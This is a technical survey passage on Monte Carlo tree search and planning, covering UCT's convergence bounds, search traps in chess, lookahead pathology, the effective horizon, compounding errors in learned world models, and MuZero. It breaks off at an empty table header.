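*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) uses the power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum. It raises each value to some power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. If nine plans earned 0.1 and one earned 1, the average is 0.19, the power mean with p = 4 is 0.56 and the maximum is 1. The method converges for a fixed horizon and shares results between different routes to the same state.

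A planner can also keep the average and increase the bonus near the root, where the averages take longest to become reliable. Coquelin and Munos analyse a version of UCT whose bonus grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every level between the node and the leaves. Its regret is at most of order 2.4^D · √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For D = 25, this bound is lower than the trivial one (a loss of at most 1 per iteration) only after about 10^22 iterations. The large bonus also makes the search sample both actions about equally for a very long time, even if every plan under one earns 0 and every plan under the other earns 1.

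A planner needs to know something about how rewards vary to benefit from easy cases like that. Coquelin and Munos propose another algorithm for trees in which the values of leaves below a node differ by at most a known, small amount. A few samples can then rule out a whole branch.

Levin tree search, which expands nodes in order of depth divided by path probability, does not average rewards. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) describes a version that also starts new searches from nodes it finds along the way and can use intermediate rewards to help choose where. The intermediate rewards in the D-chain are all misleading, but the search still needs at most (D + 1) · 2^D steps. For D = 25, that is about 870 million, or 26 times the number of leaves.

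### The corrected bonus and its constants

Shah and colleagues repaired the theory by replacing the logarithm with a power of N. Their bonus is

b · N^(1/4) / √n,

with a different multiplier b for each level of the tree. Apart from b, this is the same as √(√N / n), the bonus in the table above. The AlphaGo family's √N / (n + 1) is similar in that it also grows as a power of N. The proof covers problems with certain outcomes, bounded rewards and finitely many actions, and needs a single best action at each node. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends the central step of this kind of analysis to random outcomes.

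In the setting of Shah and colleagues, the program looks H steps ahead and scores the states it reaches there with a value function that is wrong by at most ε₀. Rewards lose value by a factor γ per step. After n iterations, the expected error at the root is at most

γ^H · ε₀ + O(1/√n).

The first part of this error remains no matter how long the search runs. With γ = 0.99, looking 25 steps ahead reduces the value function's error by only 22%, and halving it takes 69 steps.

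The second part shrinks as n grows, but the O-notation omits a constant that grows very quickly with depth. In the proof, the multiplier at each level depends on the square of the multiplier one level below. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a difference of 0.1 between the better and the worse action, a multiplier of b at one level becomes at least 1,600b² at the next level up. Starting from 1, that gives 1,600, then about 4 billion, then about 3 × 10^22. A bonus of this size is far larger than any difference between the averages, so the program samples all actions about equally until n is extremely large. Smaller multipliers may well work better in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

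Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, derives a much smaller constant, proportional to the horizon times the number of actions, but it includes only the properties of the problem and leaves out the algorithm's own multipliers. Chang calls the 1/√n rate "dispiriting" and compares it with the faster ln n / n rate of plain UCB1 when each complete plan is treated as a separate slot machine. But UCB1 has to try every plan once before it can select plans by their results, and with two actions and 25 steps there are about 34 million plans.

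## Where Monte Carlo tree search succeeds and fails in practice

Monte Carlo tree search needs astronomically many iterations on the D-chain, an artificial problem that misleads the search at every step. It can also fail on ordinary problems, most simply when random play almost never reaches the goal. It succeeds when a quickly computed estimate of a state's value is good enough to rank the actions, and neural networks can learn such estimates even for chess and formal mathematics.

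### Goals that random play rarely reaches

Suppose a robot starts at the closed left end of a corridor, and its goal is 50 steps to the right. It can step left or right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within 100 steps, and 0 otherwise. About one in 1.8 million random rollouts succeeds.

Until a rollout reaches the goal, every action at every node has an average value of 0, so the exploration bonus makes UCT try left and right about equally often, much like a random walk. After a million iterations, the chance that UCT has reached the goal is about 42%. In a longer corridor of 100 steps, with a limit of 200, a rollout succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Breadth-first search with a table of visited states solves this problem in 100 expansions.

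Random rollouts are more useful if the reward depends on how quickly the robot arrives. James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, consider a corridor where each step costs 1 and every rollout continues until it reaches the goal. From position s in a corridor of N steps, a random walk takes

(N − s)(N + s + 1)

steps on average. For N = 50, that is 2,550 steps from the start and 2,548 from the next position. These are terrible estimates of the true distances, 50 and 49, but they rank the two positions correctly, and a planner needs only the ranking to choose an action. The difference of two steps is hard to see, however. Single rollouts vary by about 2,000 steps, so it takes millions of them per action to reveal which is better.

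Schramm and Boularias (2024), in *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search through State Occupancy Regularization*, tested two planners in square mazes with random walls and the goal on the opposite side from the start. One was AlphaZero, which uses a neural network instead of random rollouts, adapted to continuous movement. The other was their own method, Volume-MCTS. Each planner had 5,000 rollouts per attempt. The table shows the average reward by maze size, measured in tiles along one side.

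| Planner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained network | 36 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, trained network | 45 | 42 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volume-MCTS, untrained network | 49 | 46 | 43 | 38 | 33 | 31 | 22 | 7 |
| Volume-MCTS, trained network | 44 | 47 | 45 | 40 | 38 | 25 | 22 | 26 |

After 1,000 expansions, AlphaZero's search tree was still close to the start. Its exploration bonus depends on how often the program has tried an action, not on whether the action leads anywhere new, so ten steps that circle back to the start get the same bonus as ten steps into unexplored states. Training doesn't solve this, because a network that never receives a reward has little to learn from. AlphaZero's training was also unstable in these experiments, which may have worsened its results after training.

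Volume-MCTS divides the maze into boxes, one around each state it has reached. It is more likely to expand a state with a large box or a valuable-looking path, so the tree grows into empty regions. A version that ignored rewards did almost as well in most mazes, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from spreading out. Schramm and Boularias prove that, under mild conditions on the movement, the number of expansions needed to reach a region t steps away grows no faster than t². The constant in this bound becomes very large if the state has many dimensions, so the result is most useful for navigation.

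### Traps in chess

Before neural networks, Monte Carlo tree search was the leading method for computer Go but did badly at chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, attribute the difference to *search traps*. A move leads into a level-k trap if the opponent can then force a win within k moves, counting both players' moves.

Researchers looked for traps in 200 games between grandmasters and 200 games in which a third of the moves were random and a chess program chose the rest. After 47 moves, counting both players' moves, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and as many as 15% of the others contained a trap of level 5 or less. The researchers did not measure Go, but they argue that traps are rare there because the player with more territory wins. A single move in Go seldom ends the game abruptly when another would let it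 continue for dozens of moves.

A trap is hard to find by sampling because only a few lines of play reveal it. If the opponent has 30 possible moves per turn and must find three particular ones, random play follows the winning line once in 27,000 games, and the position looks normal in the rest. Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT as many nodes as an exhaustive search needs to find the trap, then compared its estimate for the trap move with its estimate for the move it ranked highest. They scored a certain loss as −1 and a certain win as +1, so every trap move should score close to −1.

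| Level of the trap | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

Ramanujan and colleagues then started UCT from the position after the trap move, so that every iteration examined it. For the level-3 trap, UCT's estimate of the position's value soon fell to −1. For levels 5 and 7, the estimate generally stayed above −0.15, even when UCT searched ten times as many nodes as exhaustive search needed, although a few runs found the level-7 trap. For the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its iterations on positions more than five moves deep, although finding the trap required searching only five moves deep. They conclude that UCT probably also overlooks less extreme mistakes, such as losing a piece.

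Averaging can also make UCT choose badly when there is no opponent. James and colleagues had it search for the highest point of a curve by repeatedly choosing the left or right half of an interval. The left half of the curve oscillated rapidly between 0.5 and 1, with an average height of about 0.82. The right half had a broad peak with a height of 0.85. UCT first concentrated on the broad peak, then moved to the left half too late to get reliable estimates there. After 50,000 iterations, the points it chose had an average height of 0.67, so a random point on the left would have been better on average.

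### When more search leads to worse moves

UCT can choose worse moves when it has more time. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed this with artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win. Each other move loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*. When γ = 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and when γ = 1, only one does.

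Suppose γ = 1 and each position has two moves. From a winning position, one move keeps the win, and from a losing position neither helps. The table shows the fraction of positions that are wins for the first player after a correct or incorrect first move.

| Moves from the start | Wins after the right first move | Wins after the wrong first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
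| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 66.6% |

The difference between the two moves' average evaluations halves with every additional move of lookahead. A planner with a perfect evaluation function would choose correctly if it looked one move ahead, but could hardly tell the two moves apart if it averaged the evaluations of all positions ten moves ahead. UCT counteracts this by gradually concentrating on good moves, but its exploration bonus keeps it trying bad ones.

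Nguyen and Ramanujan ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with a depth of 50 moves and between 10 and 100,000 iterations. They modelled the evaluation function's errors on those of the chess program Stockfish. With γ = 1, longer searches led to worse first moves for every exploration constant, branching factor and evaluation function they tried. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the exploration constant was high, and with γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. They also proved that the effect occurs for γ = 1, but the proof requires an exploration constant of more than 200,000 for a search of 10,000 nodes, far higher than the values at which the effect appeared in the experiments.

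Exhaustive search with alpha-beta pruning had the same problem when γ was 0.7 or more, so averaging is not the only cause. These games are also harsher than real ones because the critical rate is the same everywhere. In chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan analysed with Stockfish, the rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of cases, but later in the game it was close to either 1 or 0 in most positions. They leave open whether UCT gets worse with more search in any real application, and recommend testing it at several search lengths before relying on it.

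### Choosing how far to look ahead

If a task is too long to simulate to the end, someone has to choose how many steps ahead the search looks. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *LRTDP vs. UCT for Online Probabilistic Planning*, studied what happens when this choice is wrong. They used the 80 problems from a 2011 planning competition, ten from each of eight families, all with actions that had random outcomes. The winner, PROST, used UCT with a lookahead of 15 steps for every problem.

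Their own planner, GOURMAND, sets the lookahead automatically. It simulates sequences of actions, updates the value of each visited state from the values of its successors, and can detect when these values have settled. This lets it solve the problem for a lookahead of one step, then two, and so on, and learn how far it can look ahead in the time available. UCT never stops trying inferior actions, so it gives no reliable sign that it has finished. In the table, 1 is the best score any planner reached, and 0 is the better of the scores for acting randomly and doing nothing.

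| Problem family | PROST (UCT, 15 steps) | GOURMAND |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Crossing Traffic | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Game of Life | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Sysadmin | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Traffic | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| All eight families | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The planner PROST lost overall because of the Navigation and Crossing Traffic problems, where the goal can be far away and the first few moves matter most. In Crossing Traffic, someone has to cross a motorway by taking a safe detour or dashing between the cars. If the detour takes more steps than the planner looks ahead, only the dash seems to reach the other side.

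Looking too far ahead did UCT less harm. Game of Life, Sysadmin and Traffic need a lookahead of at most about eight steps, but an action can have a huge number of possible outcomes. Kolobov and colleagues had expected UCT to waste time searching beyond the steps it needed, but it beat GOURMAND in all three domains. They suspect that UCT settles on good actions long before its estimates of their values are accurate.

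### Replacing rollouts with a learned value

AlphaZero plays chess with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, despite the game's traps. As in AlphaGo Zero, a neural network supplies the policy, and its estimate of the final result replaces the rollout.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network learns from games the program plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network then guides the next games. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, generated on 5,000 of Google's AI processors (TPUs).

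AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, with one minute per move. It examined 80,000 positions per second, or 4.8 million per move, while Stockfish examined 70 million per second, or 4.2 billion per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it searched 40,000 positions per second, compared with 35 million for the champion program Elmo, and won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. It also gained more playing strength from extra thinking time than either opponent did, so there was no sign that longer searches made its moves worse.

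During training, the program used only 800 simulations per move. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, so more than 1,200 positions lie just two moves ahead. The search could examine only a small selection of lines, and the network had to estimate how the rest of the game would go. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because errors in individual estimates tend to cancel out, whereas exhaustive search passes the most extreme error up to the root. Averaging also hides traps from plain UCT, but the learned policy presumably helps because it can direct the search to a dangerous reply straight away.

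Domshlak and Feldman reviewed earlier programs that used UCT successfully and found that they also relied on additional value estimates. The Go program MoGo scored each move partly by the results of all simulated games in which a player made that move later. This estimate was worth several thousand simulations, and with it MoGo played best when the exploration bonus was zero.

### Searching for proofs

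*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which applies the same approach to mathematical proofs in Lean. A state consists of what the program has established and what it still has to prove. An action is a *tactic*, a short command that advances the proof by a step. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it, so the outcome model is exact and a long proof is as reliable as a short one.

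The reward is −1 per tactic, so the value of a state corresponds to the number of steps still needed. If a tactic splits the task into several parts that must all be proved, the value depends only on the part with the longest proof. Two parts of ten steps each count as ten steps, not twenty, which encourages the program to divide a proof evenly. Tactics are text, and there is no complete list to choose from, so a network with three billion parameters proposes a limited number in each state. The network also estimates the remaining length of the proof.

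The program trained on about 80 million formal problems that a language model had translated from a million problems in ordinary language. Early in training, it could not reach a 30% solve rate on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, even with a very long search. By the end, it reached that rate with 300 simulations.

| Computing time per problem | Problems solved |
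|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% |
| 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days, including extra training | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days, including extra training | 58.3% |

AlphaProof solved only about ten percentage points more problems when it searched 360 times as long. Extra training on variants of a problem, such as simplified or more general versions, improved the network for that problem. This training also took far more computing time than the longer search, so the comparison does not show how much an equally long search would have achieved. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, with two to three days of extra training for each. The two it failed to solve were in combinatorics, its weakest subject, where it solved only about 20% of past problems even with extra training.

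### The effective horizon

Learned values explain why AlphaZero and AlphaProof manage with short searches, but random rollouts alone are also good enough for many tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a planner must look ahead in that case. They analyse a simple algorithm called GORP, which tries every sequence of k actions from the current state and scores each one with the average of m random rollouts. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next state. With A actions per state and a task of T steps, this takes T²·A^k·m simulated steps in total, which one can also write as

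T²·A^H, where H = k + log_A m.

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Longer lookahead and more rollouts both increase H. With three actions, looking one step further adds as much to H as tripling the number of rollouts.

The effective horizon is about as long as the task when only one sequence of actions earns a reward. It is short when every correct action earns a point, even if the task is long and all the points arrive at the end, because random rollouts reach the end and each early correct action raises their average score. Delayed rewards are therefore a problem only when early actions make no visible difference to the results of random play.

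In 104 of Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 problems, always choosing the action with the best average result under random play is optimal, so one step of lookahead is enough, given sufficiently many rollouts. The learning algorithm PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million simulated steps, compared with about 10^25 in the worst case for a game of this length. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

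They also compared the effective horizon with other measures of difficulty. The table shows how well each measure ranked the problems PPO solved by the number of steps PPO needed, and how often the measure correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. Always predicting success would have been right in 61% of cases.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of action sequences | 0.24 | 63% |
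| Number of states | 0.26 | 67% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 72% |
| Lookahead needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% |

The effective horizon was also the best predictor for DQN, which learns a value for each action. It did less well at predicting how much intermediate rewards would help when Laidlaw and colleagues added them to some of the problems. In that test, it was the better predictor for PPO, but the measure that ignores later rewards was better for DQN.

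The definition applies only to deterministic problems, though *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to problems with random outcomes. The definition also does not account for a neural network's ability to apply what it has learned in one state to similar states.

### Applying the effective horizon to the failures

By this measure, the computation needed for planning depends on how far ahead the planner must look, not on the length of the task. In the D-chain, exiting looks better than continuing until the search reaches the very end, so the effective horizon is the chain's full length. In the 50-step corridor with a single reward, GORP needs roughly a million rollouts before it is likely to see the goal, which gives an effective horizon of about 20 steps or more. But breadth-first search solves the corridor easily because it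 has so few states. The effective horizon therefore measures difficulty for planners that rely on random rollouts, and not necessarily for other methods.

The success of Monte Carlo tree search also depends on how it scores the states it reaches. In Nguyen and Ramanujan's games with γ = 1 and two moves per position, random play to a depth of 50 gives a difference of one part in 2^49 between the right and wrong first moves, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of rollouts. With a perfect evaluation function, one move of lookahead is enough. AlphaZero's learned values are imperfect, but they similarly reduce the lookahead needed in chess.

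Planning usually takes little computation when it requires only a short lookahead, but search traps are an exception for UCT. Detecting a level-5 trap requires looking only six moves ahead. With 30 moves per position, alpha-beta search can cover those six moves completely by evaluating about 54,000 final positions if it tries the best moves first. UCT misses the trap because it searches a few lines much more deeply instead.

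Kolobov and colleagues' results show that, in practice, nobody knows the necessary lookahead in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate it only because they had listed every state of each problem, up to tens of millions, and a planner that could do that would hardly need to sample. GOURMAND doesn't need to know the lookahead in advance because it keeps increasing it until time runs out, but if the goal is still out of reach then, it has no more information than UCT about which way to go.

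## Outcome models and the limits of short lookahead

Most of the planners described so far had an exact outcome model, such as the rules of chess or a simulator. A robot, or a program that sees only the screen of a video game, usually has to learn its outcome model from experience. A learned model is never exact, and its errors grow as the planner looks further ahead. Looking only a short way ahead limits these errors, but the planner then depends on how well it scores the states where it stops. Two experiments from 2026 show that poor scoring can ruin long plans even when the predictions are good or perfect.

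### How prediction errors grow

A learned model usually predicts one step at a time. To look ten steps ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting state, so after the first step the model works only from its own output. By the earlier formula for error-free plans, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time predicts 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Some world models avoid part of this problem by predicting several steps at once.

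This calculation suits puzzles, where a predicted state is either right or wrong. The predicted position of a robot arm is always slightly wrong, and the question is whether later steps magnify the error. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, split the error after t steps into two main parts:

(error after t − 1 steps) × (gain of step t) + (new error made at step t).

The gain measures how far apart two slightly different states end up after the same action. It is below 1 for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl and above 1 for a pencil balanced on its tip. If every step adds an error of size e and the gain is always g, the total after H steps is at most

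e · (1 + g + g² + ... + g^(H−1)).

After 50 steps, this comes to about 10e for a gain of 0.9, 50e for a gain of 1, and more than 1,100e for a gain of 1.1.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a similar bound for programs that choose their actions with a policy. A wrong prediction adds to the error in two ways, because the predicted state is wrong and the policy responds to it with a different action, which moves the predicted path further from the real one. The bound on the reward error holds only if the gain, including this second effect, is below 1 when multiplied by the discount factor (the factor by which rewards lose value per step).

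### Why search finds the model's mistakes

A planner compares many imagined futures and picks the one that looks best. That future may look best because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the model's average accuracy on typical predictions may not hold for the chosen plan.

The delivery problem has 144 combinations of a state and a possible action. Suppose a learned model predicts 143 of them correctly. Its only mistake is to predict that package 2 moves from B to C when the truck drives from A to C with package 1 on board. This model is 99.3% accurate on randomly chosen steps, yet breadth-first search with it returns a false plan every time. In the model, loading package 1, driving to C and unloading solves the problem in three actions. In reality, this plan leaves package 2 in B, and the shortest plan that works has six actions.

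More search makes such errors more likely. Suppose one plan is worth 2 points and the model estimates its value correctly. The other plans are worth nothing, but the model's estimates of them contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 10 worthless plans, at least one looks better than the good plan in 21% of cases. With 100, this happens in 90% of cases, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. Averaging many rollouts of each plan does not help, because every rollout repeats the model's mistake.

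Zhang and colleagues observed something similar in planning from images. They compared their model, SALT, with LeWorldModel, a 2026 world model that turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the embedding of the next image. In SALT, the gain depends only on the action, not the state, and they trained it on chains of five predictions instead of single ones. SALT's one-step errors were 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as LeWorldModel's, but the planner reached its goal in 92.7% of episodes with SALT and 82.7% with LeWorldModel, averaged over four tasks.

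Most of this gain came from one task, moving a cube with a robot arm, where success rose from 67% to 94%. With LeWorldModel, 23.3% of the episodes in this task failed after a plan that had looked good, and the model's estimate of the remaining cost rose sharply once it received an image of the real outcome. With SALT, only 2.0% of episodes failed this way. Zhang and colleagues trained one model of each kind per task, so some of the difference may be due to chance. In another task, the two models were nearly equal.

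### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

How wrong can the predicted value of a plan be? Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's prediction differs from reality with a probability of at most ε per step. After t steps, the chance that the predicted path has left the real one is at most tε, and from then on the predicted reward can be wrong by a full point at every step. Over H steps, the error is therefore at most

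ε · (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (H − 1)) = ε · H(H − 1)/2,

or about half the one-step error times the horizon squared. One factor of H comes from the number of opportunities to go wrong, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake goes on affecting. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives the same explanation for the H² in a related bound. In the standard version, known as the simulation lemma, rewards lose value by a factor γ per step, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.

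Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this reasoning overstates the error over long horizons, because tε eventually exceeds 1 and no probability can. The chance that the two paths are still together after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t. For a fixed horizon, this lowers the limit to

H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε.

A simple example reaches this limit exactly. In reality, a state earns one point per step forever, but the model predicts a chance ε at every step of moving to a state that earns nothing. The table shows both limits for ε = 0.001, as a share of the highest possible total reward.

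| Horizon | Simple bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 500% | 90% |

These limits apply to a single given policy. If a planner picks the policy that looks best in the model, its loss can be up to twice as large, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the bound on this loss is 735 points out of 1,000. A loss that large would require every mistake to lose as many points as possible.

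### Shorter horizons for less accurate models

A planner can limit the effect of model errors by carrying out only the first action of its plan, observing the real state and planning again. The model then has to be accurate only over the lookahead depth. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner using a model estimated from data can perform better by looking less far ahead, even with unlimited computing time.

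Let H be the horizon over which the rewards really count, h the shorter horizon the planner uses, and e the size of the model's statistical error. If rewards are at most 1 per step, their bound on the planner's loss is

(H − h) + 2h² · e.

The first part is the loss from ignoring rewards after h steps. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which again grows with the square of h. If e is fixed, the sum is smallest at h = 1/(4e). For e = 0.01, this is 25 steps, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 1,000. Since e is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, doubling the best planning horizon takes about four times as much data.

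The bound is too pessimistic for choosing a depth. For a problem with ten states and two actions, reducing e to 0.01 takes about 68,000 samples of each action in each state. Even then, with H = 100 and h = 25, the bound allows a loss of 87.5 points out of 100.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting, in which a flexible method fits chance patterns in its data. A planner that looks only one step ahead always takes the largest immediate reward, so it can arrive at only one policy, apart from ties. The further it looks, the more policies could be best under some outcome model. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best in this way at a long enough horizon. With little data and so many candidates, a planner is likely to pick a policy that only seems good because of the samples it happened to see.

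They tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, using models estimated from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. Although rewards counted over about 100 steps, the best planning horizon was on average only two to three steps, and it grew with the amount of data.

The same pattern appeared when UCT planned in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot collects rocks of unknown quality. The simulator was exact, but UCT's estimates of future outcomes are still inaccurate because it samples only a small part of the tree. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 rollouts per decision, an intermediate search depth was always the best of those tested, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts. The harm from looking too far depends on the problem, though. In the planning competition that Kolobov and colleagues analysed, UCT still performed well with more lookahead than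 it needed.

Learned world models also tend to work best with short rollouts. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the lookahead of one planner on four simulated control tasks without changing the model. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual depth of six, and planning took three to five times as long. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports even shorter limits for policies that learn from imagined experience. With models that predicted one step at a time, performance on most of nine tasks peaked with rollouts of one or two steps.

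The best lookahead depth can differ between states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns how much error the model accumulates around each state and looks further ahead where the model is reliable. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari instead study planning with an exact model and identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short lookahead.

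### MuZero's learned model

A model does not have to predict everything to be useful for search. In a video game, for example, the background scenery may not affect the score. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepMind's MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its outcome model instead of receiving the rules.

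MuZero has three parts that train together. The first turns recent observations, such as the board or the screen, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and the reward. The third produces a policy and a value for each hidden state, which Monte Carlo tree search uses as in AlphaZero.

During training, the program feeds the model five consecutive actions from a real game. It then adjusts all three parts so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match later results, and the predicted policies match the search's choices. This procedure does not require the hidden state to describe the board or the screen.

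In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but still matched a search with a perfect model when both had up to ten seconds. On 57 Atari games it set a new record for average scores, but search helped much less than in Go. Performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and the learned policy did well even with a single simulation. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

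The theory behind such models is called *value equivalence*. A model is good enough for a set of policies if it predicts their values correctly, even if it is wrong about everything else. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fewer models qualify as the set grows, and in the limit only the true model does. This is a problem for planning because search is meant to improve on the current policy, and the model has had little training on the alternatives.

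He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, using two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. Predictions over short sequences were almost exact, but the errors grew with length, even for MuZero's own usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences it was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training predicted rewards very inaccurately for the better policies MuZero learned later, so a deeper search in those models would not have found them.

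He and colleagues then ran the search without guidance from the learned policy, and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model to isolate the effect of the outcome model. Unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it was far worse than the same search with the true model. With the policy's guidance, search improved on the policy alone in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, though much less than with the true model. In Breakout it did not improve on the policy.

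The learned policy therefore protects the search from the model's mistakes. The exploration bonus favours actions to which the policy gives a high probability, so the search mostly follows familiar actions, for which the model is accurate. This also makes the search less likely to find a better but unfamiliar plan. The results for Go suggest that this drawback need not be serious when a program has trained on an enormous number of games, but He and colleagues did not test Go.

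### Chance events and hidden information

MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random outcomes to later work and did not address games with hidden cards, such as poker. Random outcomes and hidden cards both make the tree wider. If every action has k possible outcomes, the tree has (bk)^d nodes at depth d instead of b^d. With three actions and two outcomes each, it has about 60 million nodes at depth 10 instead of 59,049. A fixed sequence of actions is also no longer enough, because the best next action may depend on earlier outcomes.

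If part of the state is hidden, the planner needs a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state it could be in. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how the planner updates this belief after every observation. The tree then branches on every possible observation as well as every action, and each node holds a belief instead of one state. If the delivery planner did not know in which city either package was waiting, it would start with nine possible states. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) supports the idea that shorter planning horizons can be better, especially when the planner sees only part of the state.

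### Perfect predictions and a distant target

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested whether prediction errors are the only obstacle to long plans. They gave a planner the simulator itself as its outcome model, which eliminates those errors. They used 16 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object, which take an expert program between 16 and 53 control steps.

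The planner uses the *cross-entropy method*. It samples 100 random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the ten best and samples new sequences similar to those. After three rounds, it carries out the first step of the resulting sequence, observes the real state and plans again. It scores each sequence by how close it gets to the target at any point along the way. Alrasheed and colleagues used a state from an expert's solution as the target, either five or twenty steps ahead of the arm's current position.

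With a perfect simulator and five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. With a learned world model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes with the more distant target.

The planner fails because its rollouts stop 15 steps before the target, and the remaining distance is a poor guide to progress. The arm may first have to move away from the target, for example to grip an object. Also, if no sequence gets near the target, good and bad sequences receive almost the same score. With the learned model, the best of 100 random sequences came about 40% closer than the average one to a target five steps away, but only 7% closer to a target twenty steps away. In a task where the arm must close a drawer, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's next moves. Greedy search has the same difficulty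 on a plateau or in a local minimum.

Improving the learned predictor helped little. A network 81 times as large predicted better, but it could not rank actions reliably for more distant targets. Training on chains of five predictions instead of single steps extended the reliable range from five steps to ten, and training on chains of twenty extended it no further. Rollout length during planning mattered more. For a target twenty steps away, 33% of random sequences scored better than the expert's moves with five-step rollouts, 16% with ten-step rollouts, and none with twenty-step rollouts.

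Alrasheed and colleagues then used the learned model to control the arm through whole tasks. The planner received either an image of the completed task or subgoals from an expert's solution of the same episode. The table shows the share of episodes in which it succeeded.

| Planning method | Five-step rollouts | Thirty-step rollouts, same computation | Thirty-step rollouts, six times the computation |
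|---|---|---|---|
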